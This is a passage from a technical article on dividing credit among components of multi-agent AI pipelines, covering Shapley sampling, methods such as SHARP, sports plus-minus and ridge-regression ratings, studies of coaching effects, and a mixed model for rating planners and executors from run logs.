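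Every further component doubles the number of configurations. Ten components would need 1,024 configurations and 512,000 runs. The usual remedy is to sample orders:

1. Choose a task and put the components in a random order.
2. Run the task with reference components only.
3. Put in the tested components one at a time, in that order, and run the task again after each.
4. Credit each component with the change in the result when it went in.
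5. Repeat with new tasks and orders, and average each component's credits.

Testing one order of ten components takes 11 runs, so 1,000 orders take 11,000. At success rates around 50%, each component's share then has a standard error of about two percentage points. The shares still add up exactly to the measured total, because the changes within each order do.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls Shapley sampling unworkable for large teams because the computation it requires grows combinatorially. Computation does grow that way if you try every combination. With a fixed number of sampled orders, it grows only in proportion to the number of components, although 11,000 agent runs may still be far too many.

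The planner's credit can also depend, awkwardly, on how the engineers divide the execution work, even if the pipeline behaves identically. Suppose 12 points of the gain appear only when the planner and all three executors are the tested ones. The ordinary Shapley value gives each of the four 3 points. If one executor did all three jobs, the planner would get 6.

The Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups, prevents this. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group stay together. The planner comes either before all three executors or after all of them, so it gets 6 of the 12 points, and the executors share the other 6 equally. Computing the planner's share takes only four configurations, or 2,000 runs: all references, the tested planner alone, the three tested executors alone, and everything together. Dividing the executors' share among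 them still takes all 16 configurations.

### Training planners and workers with marginal credit

Several research teams use this kind of credit as a training reward, because a reward based only on the final answer, like a single success rate, doesn't separate the planner's errors from the executor's.

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a single model, Qwen3-8B, to act as both planner and workers under different prompts. The model produces eight runs for each question. Every agent's reward has three parts: whether the final answer was right (weight 0.9), the agent's marginal credit (0.9), and how many of its tool calls were valid (0.1).

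To calculate a worker's credit, SHARP masks that worker's contribution and checks whether the answer is still right. In one example, the planner had to find what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. With the browsing worker's report, it correctly answered 92%. With the report masked, it guessed 85%. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the worker's credit is 1 − 0 = 1.

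SHARP uses leave-one-out credit, despite the "Shapley" in its full name. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes SHARP as sampling coalitions of agents, but SHARP's equations contain no such step. The planner's credit is the average of the workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, multiplied by a constant. Because this calculation doesn't involve masking or replacing the planner, and negative worker credits are dropped, the planner never gets negative marginal credit, however bad its plan was. If two workers find the same fact, masking either one changes nothing, so both workers and the planner get zero.

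The training results are positive but modest. Across four benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for the best rival, which gives all agents the same reward. The effect of each kind of credit is visible on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer:

| Marginal credit in training | Score on MuSiQue |
|---|---|
| None | 47.00 |
| Planner only | 47.60 |
| Workers only | 48.00 |
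| Both | 50.76 |

Most of the gain seems to depend on using both kinds of credit together, but the test set has only 200 questions, so 3.76 points is a difference of seven or eight questions. The full credit calculation nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained system used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100.

SHARP's credits also roughly show how much delegated work matters. After training, 13.0% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. In the remaining 83% or so, masking the worker did not change whether the answer was right. Presumably some of those calls were useless and others duplicated something that the planner or another worker already had.

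Credit is reliable only if the answers are graded correctly. The paper's example of a harmful worker is from a question about which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties did not exist yet, which is historically right. When that report was masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", evidently the answer the benchmark expected, so the worker got negative credit for an accurate report.

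*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also uses leave-one-out credit, to train pairs of agents such as a Thinker that proposes reasoning and a Solver that gives the answer. Each agent's credit is the change in the joint result when its contribution is removed and the other's stays fixed. According to the paper, Shapley-style credit requires too much computation for long texts.

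The full Shapley value can be practical for agents that work in parallel. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) trains groups of four agents, each of which submits a list of claims. In one run, two members reported the same true finding and a third made only wrong claims. Rewarding each member for its own success gives the first two full credit each for the same finding, and a shared team reward gives the third as much as the others. Shapley credit splits the finding between the first two and penalizes each member for its own wrong claims. Planner and executor contributions are harder to separate this way because an instruction and the work that follows from it are not items on a common list.

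### Estimating credit from a single run

CapaBench and SHARP measure contributions by running the system with something changed. Other methods have a language model estimate them from one recorded run. In the simplest, which *From Reasoning to Agentic* calls LLM-MCA, a model reads the whole history and assesses each agent's part in it. In Shapley-Coop, the agents estimate their own contributions and then negotiate over payment. Its formula uses an agent's estimated effect on the complete group as the estimate for every possible group, so the weighted average equals leave-one-out credit.

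Jiang, Zhu and Zhu use a more structured procedure. A language model traces each point that earns marks in the final output back through the run to the statements it came from, noting which agent supplied each link. The method then identifies which sets of agents were sufficient for each point, discards detours, and divides the marks equally among the agents in a set. In their example, one agent finds the key evidence, another rewrites it, and a third writes the answer directly from the original evidence. The first and third agents each get half the marks, and the rewriter gets none.

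To test this, they built a medical question-answering system with three agents and ran it with every combination of agents on 50 cases, which gives the true Shapley values. They compared three cheaper methods with these:

| Method | Rank correlation with the true values | Error | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 1.000 | 0.00 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
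| A model's overall judgment | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Tracing the run | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

Tracing was clearly the best of the three and took a seventh of the compute needed to run every combination. But the agents in this test worked on separate parts of the question and didn't influence one another. A planner influences everything its executors do, so the result may not apply to planners and executors. The main analysis also left out marking criteria on which the grader was inconsistent.

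A second test used four workflows with interacting roles, for which no true values exist. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu put errors into each agent's output and checked whether the agents with the most credit also caused the largest drops in score. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for medium and strong errors and 0.61 for weak ones. The exceptions were agents that contributed little content to the answer but had enough control over the workflow to ruin the answer. A planner could easily be such an agent. If it tells the executor to open the wrong year's report, the figures in the answer all come from the executor, and a method that traces content to its source may give the planner almost no credit.

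## How team sports rate players apart from their teammates and coaches

Sports analysts also have to divide a shared result among the people who produced it, and they can't run a crossed experiment. Coaches choose line-ups to win, so some combinations of players occur hundreds of times and most never occur. The rating methods analysts developed for such uneven records may also suit logs of agent runs, but they are easier to understand in sports.

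### Raw plus-minus

The simplest rating, raw plus-minus, goes back to ice hockey in the 1950s. It is the number of goals or points a player's team scores while the player is on the field, minus the number it concedes.

*Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (Kharrat, López Peña and McHale, 2017) gives the example of a footballer who appears in two matches. He plays the first 60 minutes of one, during which his team concedes the match's only goal, and the last 30 minutes of the other, during which his team's lead grows from 3–0 to 5–0. His plus-minus over those 90 minutes is +1, but his team does better in the 90 minutes without him, when it is three goals up. Kharrat and colleagues add up the scoring rates from the two matches instead of pooling the minutes. This gives +4.5 both with and without him, so the result no longer shows that the team did better when he was off.

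Plus-minus needs only the score and a list of who was playing, so nobody has to judge who deserves credit for each action. Such judgments can be badly biased. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the home team's own employees kept the statistics at NBA games. *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that home teams recorded about 800 more blocks and 450 more steals per season than visiting teams. The gap shrank substantially after the league began auditing its statistics in real time.

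Raw plus-minus gives everyone on the field the same credit, so it overrates mediocre players who usually appear alongside a star and underrates good players on bad teams. Kharrat and colleagues compare two players who both have a plus-minus of zero, one with the league champions and one with the bottom club. The second is probably much better, because his team breaks even when he plays and loses when he doesn't.

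### Adjusted plus-minus

In 2004 Dan Rosenbaum proposed a regression that estimates all the players' contributions at once. Terner and Franks (2020), in *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball*, write it as

*D*ᵢ = β₀ + Σₚ βₚ*x*ᵢₚ + εᵢ.

Each row *i* of the data is a stint, a stretch of play without substitutions. *D*ᵢ is the home team's margin, usually scaled to 100 possessions (turns with the ball) so that long and short stints are comparable. Each player *p* in the league has a column, where the entry *x*ᵢₚ is 1 if the player is on court for the home team, −1 if on court for the away team, and 0 otherwise. The regression estimates βₚ, the player's rating, and β₀, the home advantage. The last term, εᵢ, is the part of the margin that the line-ups don't explain.

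Suppose players A to E are at home to players F to J, and the home team wins a ten-possession stint by three points. The margin is 30 points per 100 possessions, and the row amounts to the equation

30 = β₀ + A + B + C + D + E − F − G − H − I − J + ε.

We can learn almost nothing about A from one such equation, but a season has tens of thousands of them, and A appears in many with different teammates and opponents. The ratings are the numbers that minimize the total squared error across all the equations.

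Every row has five players at +1 and five at −1, so adding a point to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. The ratings are therefore meaningful only relative to one another, and the league average can be set at zero for convenience.

The method depends on a complete record of who was on court, which the NBA did not keep systematically until the late 1990s. To rate the players of 1984–96, Jacobs had to reconstruct 2,179 games from video, logging every substitution and counting possessions by hand.

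### Three players in pairs

A small example shows how the regression separates teammates. Three players, A, B and C, play in pairs, and we ignore opponents, home advantage and luck. A and B score +10, A and C +4, and B and C +2.

Raw plus-minus gives each player the average of the two results they took part in. A gets 7, B gets 6 and C gets 3, so all three look useful.

If each pair's score is the sum of its two members' contributions, then A + B = 10, A + C = 4 and B + C = 2. The three scores total 16 and count each player twice, so A + B + C = 8. Subtracting each pair's score from 8 gives the third player's contribution, so A is 6, B is 4 and C is −2. C's raw average is positive only because A and B contribute enough to offset C's −2.

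We can solve for each player's contribution because everyone plays with everyone else. If A and B only ever play together, we know only that A + B = 10. Their contributions could be 6 and 4, or 15 and −5, and we couldn't determine which by watching the same pair play more.

Few teammates play every stint together, but many come close, and their individual ratings then depend on the few stints they play apart. Suppose A plays 100 stints alongside otherwise average teammates, some with B and some without. B's rating is the team's average result in the stints with B minus its average in those without. If luck gives single stints a standard deviation of 20 points and B plays in half of them, B's rating has a standard error of 4 points. If B plays in 96 of the 100, the standard error is over 10, because only four stints are left to measure the team without B. A's rating comes from those four stints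 alone, so it is about as uncertain.

The main weakness of Rosenbaum's method is its handling of players who are usually on court together. Terner and Franks explain that these players' ratings have so much variance that they are little help in judging each player's value.

### The ridge version

In 2010 Joseph Sill replaced ordinary regression with ridge regression, which pulls uncertain ratings towards zero. Instead of minimising only the squared errors, it minimises

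(squared errors) + λ × (sum of the squared ratings),

where λ is a penalty that the analyst chooses. If **X** is the table of 1s, −1s and 0s and **D** the list of margins, the ratings are

β̂ = (**X**ᵀ**X** + λ**I**)⁻¹**X**ᵀ**D**.

With λ at zero this is ordinary regression. Any λ above zero guarantees a single answer, even for players who are never apart.

For the inseparable A and B, ridge regression minimises (10 − A − B)² + λ(A² + B²). This expression is symmetric in A and B, so both players get the same rating, 10/(2 + λ). With a penalty of λ = 0.5, each is rated 4, whether their true values are 6 and 4 or 15 and −5. Their ratings add up to 8 instead of 10 because the penalty shrinks both towards zero.

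When all three pairs have played, the same penalty does much less to the ranking:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Ordinary regression | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 | −0.7 |

Kharrat and colleagues consider equal ratings "intuitively correct" for players whose effects can't be separated. Equal ratings are a sensible guess when nothing else is known, but they come from the penalty, not from the games, much as the Shapley value's rules divide a pair effect equally. A table of ratings doesn't show whether the games or the penalty determined the split between any given players.

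The split depends on the penalty. The lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the ratings instead of their squares, tends to give all the credit to one of two players whose effects the data can't separate.

### Choosing the penalty

With too small a penalty, the ratings fit the luck in past games. With too large a one, everybody looks average. Analysts usually choose λ by testing how well the ratings predict games that the regression has not used:

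1. Set aside some of the games.
2. Fit the ratings to the remaining games with several values of λ.
3. Use each set of ratings to predict the margins of the games set aside, given who played in them.
4. Repeat with other games set aside, and keep the λ with the smallest average error.

Ratings are best tested on whole games left out of the fitting. Stints from one game share the same injuries, tactics and form on the day, so ratings fitted to half of a game would predict the other half better than they would predict a new game.

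Good predictions show that the ratings add up correctly for the line-ups coaches use, but not that they divide credit correctly within those line-ups. If A and B always play together, ratings of 6 and 4 predict every game exactly as well as 15 and −5, because both pairs add up to 10. Terner and Franks warn that the ratings of players who often share the court are sensitive to the exact penalty, even though the penalty makes those ratings look stable.

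Statisticians also read the penalty as a prior belief. Ridge regression gives the same estimates as assuming, before any games, that players' true values follow a bell curve around the league average. A larger λ means a narrower curve. Terner and Franks suggest that playing time could improve this prior. Coaches give more minutes to players they think are good, so a player who rarely appears is probably below average.

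### Players who rarely appear

If a player's teammates and opponents are all average, and the player's margin averages *m* over *n* stints, the ridge rating is

*n* × *m* / (*n* + λ).

With λ at 100, a player who averages +5 over 900 stints is rated 4.5, while one with the same average over 25 stints is rated 1. This is usually wise, because a few lucky stints can produce a high average. But a weak player with only 25 stints is also rated close to zero, which may be much too generous.

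Some analysts drop the columns of rarely used players but keep their stints in the data, so the regression attributes the missing players' effects to the remaining players. In *Dummy RAPM*, Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) tried a compromise on 16 NBA seasons. They dropped the columns of players who averaged less than ten minutes per appearance and added ten columns that record only how many such players each side had on court, from one to five.

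They chose the ten-minute threshold by fitting ratings to games from October to December and predicting those in January and February. Then they refitted the ratings on all games up to February and predicted those in March and April.

The typical error in predicting a game's final margin fell only 0.3%, from 12.897 points to 12.856, but the new version did better in 13 of the 16 seasons. The results were less conclusive when compared with keeping a separate column for everybody. Dropping players without counting them did slightly worse, and counting them did slightly better, by 0.026 points, a difference that could be chance.

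The added columns also suggest that rarely used players are weaker. The home team's margin was 1.59 points per 100 possessions lower with one of them in the home line-up, and 0.82 higher with one in the away line-up. These figures may partly reflect when coaches use such players, for example when someone better is injured.

Even the improved ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in final margins, although the predictions used the line-ups that actually played. A simple sum of the players' ratings leaves out most of what decides a single basketball game.

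### Few goals and inseparable teammates

Individual players are harder to rate in hockey than in basketball, because a hockey team scores only two to four goals in a typical game and groups of players take the ice together. Macdonald (2012), in *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression*, mentions Henrik and Daniel Sedin, who were almost always on the ice at the same time. A regression has trouble separating their contributions.

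Two Detroit players show what the statistical penalty does in such cases. Pavel Datsyuk spent 90% of his power-play time, when the opponents are a player short, with Nicklas Lidstrom. Without the statistical penalty, Datsyuk's power-play attack rating was below zero and Lidstrom's was near 4 goals per 60 minutes, which is implausibly high. As Macdonald raised the penalty, the two ratings moved towards each other. In the published ratings, Datsyuk has 0.77 and Lidstrom has 1.37.

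Macdonald finds these figures more believable because most people regard Datsyuk as an elite attacker. The figures are probably closer to the truth. But ridge regression would have drawn the two ratings together anyway, so their agreement with Datsyuk's reputation is only weak evidence that they divide the credit correctly.

Because goals are scarce, Macdonald also rated players on shots. There are about ten shots for every goal, so luck averages out faster. The standard error of Alex Ovechkin's offensive rating at even strength fell from 0.18 with goals to 0.07 with shots, while the rating hardly changed (0.46 and 0.45, with shots converted into expected goals).

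However, shots don't measure quite the same thing as goals. Sidney Crosby's rating in the same category was 0.83 with goals and 0.42 with shots, perhaps because counting shots gives no credit for shooting well. The defender Andrei Markov was worth 13 goals a season on one measure and −3 on the other. Analysts who switch to a more frequent outcome have to check that it still reflects what they want to measure.

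Macdonald also set the penalty partly by judgment. Four methods gave different values, and Macdonald chose the highest. One of the methods was to look at the curves and see where the ratings stabilized.

### Allowing for pairs of players

Adjusted plus-minus assumes that players' contributions are additive, so it leaves out pair effects. An analyst can estimate these effects by adding a column for each pair of teammates, with a non-zero entry only when both are playing, but the number of columns makes this difficult.

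Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy (2013), in *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression*, tried this with 18,154 goals and 1,467 players from four seasons. Their model works with goals instead of stints. It estimates the odds that the home team scored a given goal, depending on who was on the ice. If *q* is the probability that it did, then

log[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = team effects + ratings of the home players − ratings of the away players.

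Gramacy and colleagues used a lasso-type penalty, which sets a rating to exactly zero unless there is strong evidence of an effect. Only about 27,000 of the more than a million possible pairs of players had been on the ice together for a goal. When they added columns for these pairs, only four had a nonzero effect, and the individual ratings hardly changed. The most interesting pair was David Krejci and Dennis Wideman of Boston, who did much worse together than their separate ratings implied.

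Gramacy and colleagues conclude that pair effects add little. They may be right about hockey, but their data could have revealed only very large effects. With six players a side, each pair of teammates was on the ice together for an average of about 20 goals. Over 20 goals, luck alone gives a team's share of the scoring a standard error of 11 percentage points. A pair that raised its team's share from 50% to 55% would be valuable to any coach, but its effect would almost certainly have been estimated as zero.

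### Why coaches are harder to rate than players

Substitutions make it possible to rate players by comparing how a team performs with and without each one. Coaches are harder to rate because they aren't substituted. A coach influences all the players throughout every game and usually stays with one team for a season or more.

Adding a column for a coach to Rosenbaum's regression, with 1 for home games and −1 for away games, would add no information. Five of the coach's players are on court at any moment, so if the coach's players have played for no other coach, the coach's column is exactly one fifth of the sum of their columns. We could raise the coach's rating by 5 points and lower each of the coach's players' ratings by 1 without changing any prediction.

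Ridge regression would still produce an answer. Suppose a team with 15 players is 8 points per 100 possessions better than average. With a light penalty applied equally to the coach and players, the coach gets 3 of those points and the five players on court share the other 5. If the same team used 10 players, the coach would get 2.3 points. The coach's share would depend on squad size, which has nothing to do with coaching.

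To learn more, we need changes. A team may change its coach, or coaches and players may move between teams.

### A test that shuffles the coaches

*Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) uses changes of coach within a team to test whether coaches affect results at all. Coaches' average results can account for a large share of the variation between seasons (this share is called *r*²) even if all coaches are equally good, because teams have good and bad periods for other reasons, and these raise or lower the average of whoever is in charge at the time.

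Berry and Fowler's data on American mayors show how misleading this can be. The mayors' averages accounted for 61% of the variation in local employment, and they accounted for the same share when the researchers put the mayors in a random order.

Their test is built on this kind of shuffling:

1. Calculate *r*² with the coaches in their true order.
2. Shuffle the order of the coaches within each team, but keep each coach's seasons together as a block.
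3. Calculate *r*² again with the shuffled coaches.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the shuffled order gives a higher *r*² than the true one.

If coaches matter, results should change when the coach changes, and the true order of coaches should fit the results better than most shuffled orders. Otherwise, the true order should fit about as well as a typical shuffled one.

Suppose a team has margins of +6, +5 and −1 in three seasons, the first two under coach A and the third under coach B. The coaches' averages are 5.5 and −1, and *r*² is 0.98. The only other order, with B coaching the first season and A the last two, gives an *r*² of 0.37. The true order fits better, but with only two possible orders, that would happen by chance half the time, so the test needs many teams or many coaches per team. It also needs terms of different lengths. If A and B had each coached two of four seasons,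 swapping them would leave the groups of seasons, and therefore *r*², unchanged.

The shuffle must keep each coach's seasons together. If it scattered them over the whole period, the shuffled coaches would no longer line up with a team's good and bad stretches as the real ones do, and the true order would fit better even if coaches made no difference.

### Results by sport

Before the test, Berry and Fowler adjusted each result for the year, the quality of the opponents and home advantage. These are their figures for games won:

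| Competition | *r*², true order | *r*², shuffled (average) | Shuffles that fit better | Estimated share due to coaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB), 1871–2016 | 0.383 | 0.328 | under 0.1% | 25% |
| American football (NFL), 1922–2016 | 0.350 | 0.318 | 1.5% | 21% |
| College football, 1900–2016 | 0.370 | 0.315 | under 0.1% | 26% |
| Basketball (NBA), 1947–2017 | 0.415 | 0.315 | under 0.1% | 30% |
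| College basketball, 1938–2017 | 0.301 | 0.254 | under 0.1% | 25% |
| Ice hockey (NHL), 1918–2017 | 0.432 | 0.372 | 0.4% | 26% |

The last column is larger than the difference between the two *r*² figures because real differences between coaches also raise the shuffled *r*² somewhat. To correct for this, Berry and Fowler simulated leagues with coach effects of known size and found which size produced the observed difference. Their simulations stopped at 30%, so the NBA figure is probably a minimum.

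*How Much Do Coaches Matter*, a conference version of the research, attributes about 20 to 30 percent of the variation in a team's success to coaches. This is variation within a team from season to season, so it leaves out lasting differences between rich and poor clubs. A share of variance also understates how much one good coach can do. If coaches account for 25 percent of the variance, a coach one standard deviation above average improves the team's success by half a standard deviation of its season-to-season variation.

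Some of the detailed results make sense for the sport. Baseball managers affected runs allowed (28%) more than runs scored (18%), perhaps because deciding when to replace a tired pitcher takes more judgment than ordering the batters. NFL coaches differed a lot in how often their teams fumbled or committed penalties, but hardly at all in how often their teams passed. The test doesn't always find an effect, and for chief executives of large companies it found no clear effect on eight of nine measures.

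Clubs sack coaches after bad seasons, which could make results track coaches' terms even if coaches had no effect. In the NFL, a season one standard deviation better than usual cut the chance of a change of coach by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%. Berry and Fowler simulated leagues in which coaches made no difference but clubs sacked them at these rates. For games won, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 4.5–8% of the time, so this problem is too small to explain the findings.

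A more serious limitation for separating coaches from players is that the test adjusts for the quality of the opponents but not of the team itself. If a new coach arrives along with better players, the test counts the players' contribution as the coach's. This may be fair in college sports, where recruiting players is part of the coach's job, but in professional leagues other people often choose the players.

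### Rating a single coach

The test can show that coaches differ without showing which ones are good. To judge an individual coach, Berry and Fowler simulate leagues in which all coaches are equally good and count how often any of them matches his record by luck. Only five of 10,000 simulated leagues had a coach who did as well for as long as Bill Belichick did in his 17 seasons with the New England Patriots, so luck is unlikely to explain his record.

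Short records are far less informative. Adam Walsh, who coached the Rams in 1945, had the best first season in NFL history, but 62% of the simulated leagues included a coach whose first season was at least as good. No coach in the league's history stands out clearly from luck on his first four seasons alone, though Paul Brown of Cleveland does after five.

Cannon, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the effects of NBA head coaches*, first try to remove the players' contribution. They rate each player over the whole season, weight the ratings by minutes played in a given game, and compare the two teams' totals. Then they estimate each coach's chance of winning at each difference in team strength. An average coach should win half the games between equally strong teams.

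For 85% of the coaches, the estimated chance of winning a game between nearly equal teams was not clearly different from 50%. It was 61% for Billy Cunningham, 56% for Gregg Popovich, and 40% for John Lucas. Phil Jackson, who won more championships than any other NBA coach, was at 51%. A season has about 33 such games, so the gap between Cunningham and Lucas is worth nearly seven wins a season.

This method probably makes coaches look more alike than they are. An adjustment makes the player ratings add up to the team's overall efficiency, so if a coach's tactics improve the whole team all season, the comparison credits the improvement to the players. Cannon and colleagues also set out to measure only tactics during games, so they leave out skill at developing players or keeping difficult ones on good terms. Coaches who start badly tend to lose their jobs, which leaves too few games to judge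 them.

The 85% therefore doesn't contradict the 20% to 30%. Berry and Fowler measure how much coaches differ as a group, including through the players they bring in and develop. Cannon and colleagues look for individual coaches who stand out after an adjustment that removes much of that difference.

### What happens after a change of coach

A team usually does better after sacking its coach. *Special ones?* (Bryson, Buraimo and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,327 dismissals and 533 resignations in the top two football divisions of France, Germany, Italy and Spain. On average, results declined in the games before a dismissal, then recovered only to about their level before the decline.

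Most of a team's recovery after a change of coach would have come anyway. Suppose a team that normally averages 1.4 points per game averages only 0.9 over ten games because of bad luck. It should average about 1.4 again over the next ten, whoever is in charge. If clubs dismiss coaches after such runs, the new coach will appear to have rescued the team. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is the reason for including unchanged reruns when replaying failed tasks.

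A team that kept its coach after equally bad results serves the same purpose as a pipeline rerun without changes. Bryson and colleagues gave more weight to the teams that kept their coach and most resembled those that changed, so that the two groups matched in recent form, league position, results relative to the betting odds and the coach's experience. After this adjustment, they found little or no benefit from either dismissals or resignations.

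Dismissals did show some longer-run benefit when the new coach stayed for at least 20 games. But clubs keep new coaches who do well, so this group is partly selected for success. An earlier Dutch study by van Ours and van Tuijl, which Bryson and colleagues review, also found that teams improved just as much without changing coach. A Danish study, however, found a gain in home games.

Changing coaches can bring no average benefit even if coaches matter a great deal. If half of all coaches add five wins a season and half subtract five, replacing one at random with another changes nothing on average, although a single replacement can gain or lose ten wins. Berry and Fowler measure how much coaches differ in their effect, while Bryson and colleagues measure the average gain from a change.

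The average hardly rises, though it should if clubs mainly dismissed bad coaches and hired better ones. This suggests that clubs often mistake bad luck for bad coaching, or can't find anyone better. Bryson and colleagues cite research on English football in which about a quarter of rehired coaches were less able than the average newcomer.

### People who move

To rate players and coaches in one model, we need some of them to change teams. Suppose coach X's team has a margin of +6 points and coach Y's team has +1. The five-point difference could be due to the coaches or the players. Then X takes over Y's team, with the same players, and its margin rises from +1 to +4, so X is worth 3 points more than Y. Under X, the first squad had a margin of +6 and the second has +4, so the first squad is worth 2 points more than the second.

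Players who move between teams also help separate a coach's effect from the players'. Once some of X's players have also played for other coaches, X's column in the regression is no longer a fixed fraction of theirs, and the model can compare how they do with and without X. Coaches can also be compared through a chain of links. If X and Y have shared a team or a player, and so have Y and Z, we can compare X with Z even if those two have shared neither. If no such chain connects two groups of teams, a model can't divide the difference between them into coaching and playing strength.

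Gramacy and colleagues' hockey model comes close to a joint rating of this kind. It estimates player ratings and an effect for each of the 30 teams at the same time. A team's effect includes the coach and everything else its players share. The goaltender Dwayne Roloson had a negative raw plus-minus, but all four teams he had played for had negative effects. His rating was zero when the model left out team effects, and including them placed him among the better players in the league.

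Players who stay with one team are much harder to separate from it. When Gramacy and colleagues added team effects, Crosby's rating fell, and the rating of Zdeno Chara, Boston's captain, dropped to zero. The model penalises player ratings much more heavily than team effects, so credit that the data can't divide between a player and his team tends to go to the team. In ridge regression, for example, if a player can't be separated from his team and his penalty is four times the team's, the team gets 80% of their joint credit. A low rating for a player who never changed teams may therefore be due more to the penalty than to how well he played.

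Using people who change teams to estimate individual contributions also assumes that each person contributes the same amount wherever they go. Bryson and colleagues point out that some of a coach's talent may be specific to one club, in which case success there won't carry over. The timing of a move can also mislead, because a coach who takes over a team after a run of bad luck will get credit for the recovery, as in the studies of dismissals.

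A single move between teams is weak evidence of how much a coach contributed to his results. George Seifert won two Super Bowls in eight seasons with the San Francisco 49ers, then had two mediocre seasons and one terrible one with the Carolina Panthers, who dismissed him. An additive model would attribute much of his earlier success to the 49ers' players and organisation. But his record could look the same if he had suited the 49ers unusually well, or had become a worse coach by the time he moved.

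## Fitting such ratings to records of agent runs

Logs of agent runs often cover some pairings of planner and executor much more than others, and a working pipeline may keep the same pairing for months.

The sports regression needs two changes to work on such logs. An agent run usually has only success or failure, with no points margin, so the regression predicts the chance of success. The task takes the place of the opponent, so the regression has to estimate each task's difficulty along with the ratings.

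### A rating model for success and failure

Let *P* be the probability that planner *i* and executor *j* complete task *t*. The model is

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *c* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *d*ᵢⱼ − *h*ₜ.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which are 0 at a success rate of 50%, 1 at 73% and 2 at 88%. On the right-hand side:

- *c* is the level for an average planner and an average executor on an average task.
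- *a*ᵢ is the planner's rating, relative to the average planner.
- *b*ⱼ is the executor's rating, relative to the average executor.
- *d*ᵢⱼ is the pair effect, which is positive if the two do better together than their ratings predict.
- *h*ₜ is the difficulty of the task.

Suppose *c* is 0.5, the planner is rated 0.8 and the executor −0.3, and their pair effect is 0.2. On a task of difficulty 1, the log-odds are 0.2 and the chance of success is 55%. On a task of difficulty −1, the log-odds are 2.2 and the chance is 90%.

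This model can show a pair effect even when two components have no special fit. Suppose success requires both a sound plan, with probability *p*, and sound execution, with probability *e*, so that the success rate is *p* × *e*. If better components raise each probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the four pairings succeed 25%, 45%, 45% and 81% of the time. The better planner then raises the log-odds of success by 0.90 with the weak executor and by 1.65 with the strong one, and the model can fit this difference only with a pair effect. Adding log-odds assumes that a strong component can make up for a weak one, which is often untrue of plans and their execution.

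### From a log to a prediction

These steps adapt the procedure of Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, to planners and executors:

1. Build a table with one row per attempt at a task. Record the task, the planner, the executor, the exact version of each, the scaffold, the limits on steps, the date and the outcome. Check the totals against any scores reported at the time.
2. Check which components ever changed partners. Remove every planner that worked with only one executor and every executor that worked with only one planner, and repeat until nothing more drops out. Fit the model to the remaining core as well as to the whole log.
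3. Fit the model. Standard software for mixed models treats the planners' ratings as draws from one bell curve, the executors' as draws from another and the pair effects as draws from a third. It estimates the width of each curve from the data and pulls uncertain ratings towards the average, much as ridge regression does.
4. Test the pair term by fitting the model without it. If the term improves the log-likelihood by more than about 1.9, the pair effects are significant at the 5% level. Run some pairings again on other days, with a separate term for each batch of runs, because the pair term otherwise absorbs outages and silent updates.
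5. Predict the pairings that nobody has run by adding the two ratings and setting the pair effect to zero. Test such predictions on pairings left out of the fit.

Checking the records first can matter more than the choice of model. Bulut found two runs whose task-by-task files contradicted their reported scores. One had reportedly solved 69.6% of its tasks, but its file marked every task as unsolved. Leaving both runs in would have raised the estimated variance of the pair effects from 0.29 to 1.67.

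For the second step, suppose a log contains the pairings A1, A2, B1, B2, C2 and D3, where letters are planners and numbers are executors. The core consists of A, B, 1 and 2. We can still compare planner C with A and B through executor 2, but we can't separate C's rating from the pair effect of C2. No pairing links D and 3 to the others.

A core can also split into blocks that share no component, and the software will still print ratings for all of them on one scale. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, warn that the model's prior assumptions can produce such estimates but can't supply the missing link between the blocks.

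The predictions in the last step are often imprecise. Suppose a planner is rated 0.8 and an executor 0.4, each with a standard error of 0.3, *c* is zero, and pair effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. For an average task, the predicted log-odds are 1.2, with a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.66. This gives a predicted success rate of 77%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 92%. More than half of the variance comes from the unknown pair effect, which cannot be estimated from runs with other partners, however many there are.

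### The closest worked case: models and scaffolds

Bulut separates the effects of language models from those of their scaffolds, a problem with the same form as separating planner error from executor error. A public leaderboard gives one score for a model and scaffold together, and teams choose both. Bulut fitted the statistical model to 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, and to 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks in a computer terminal. The shares below show how much of the variation in ability between runs is due to each part.

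| Runs | Number | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, core | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

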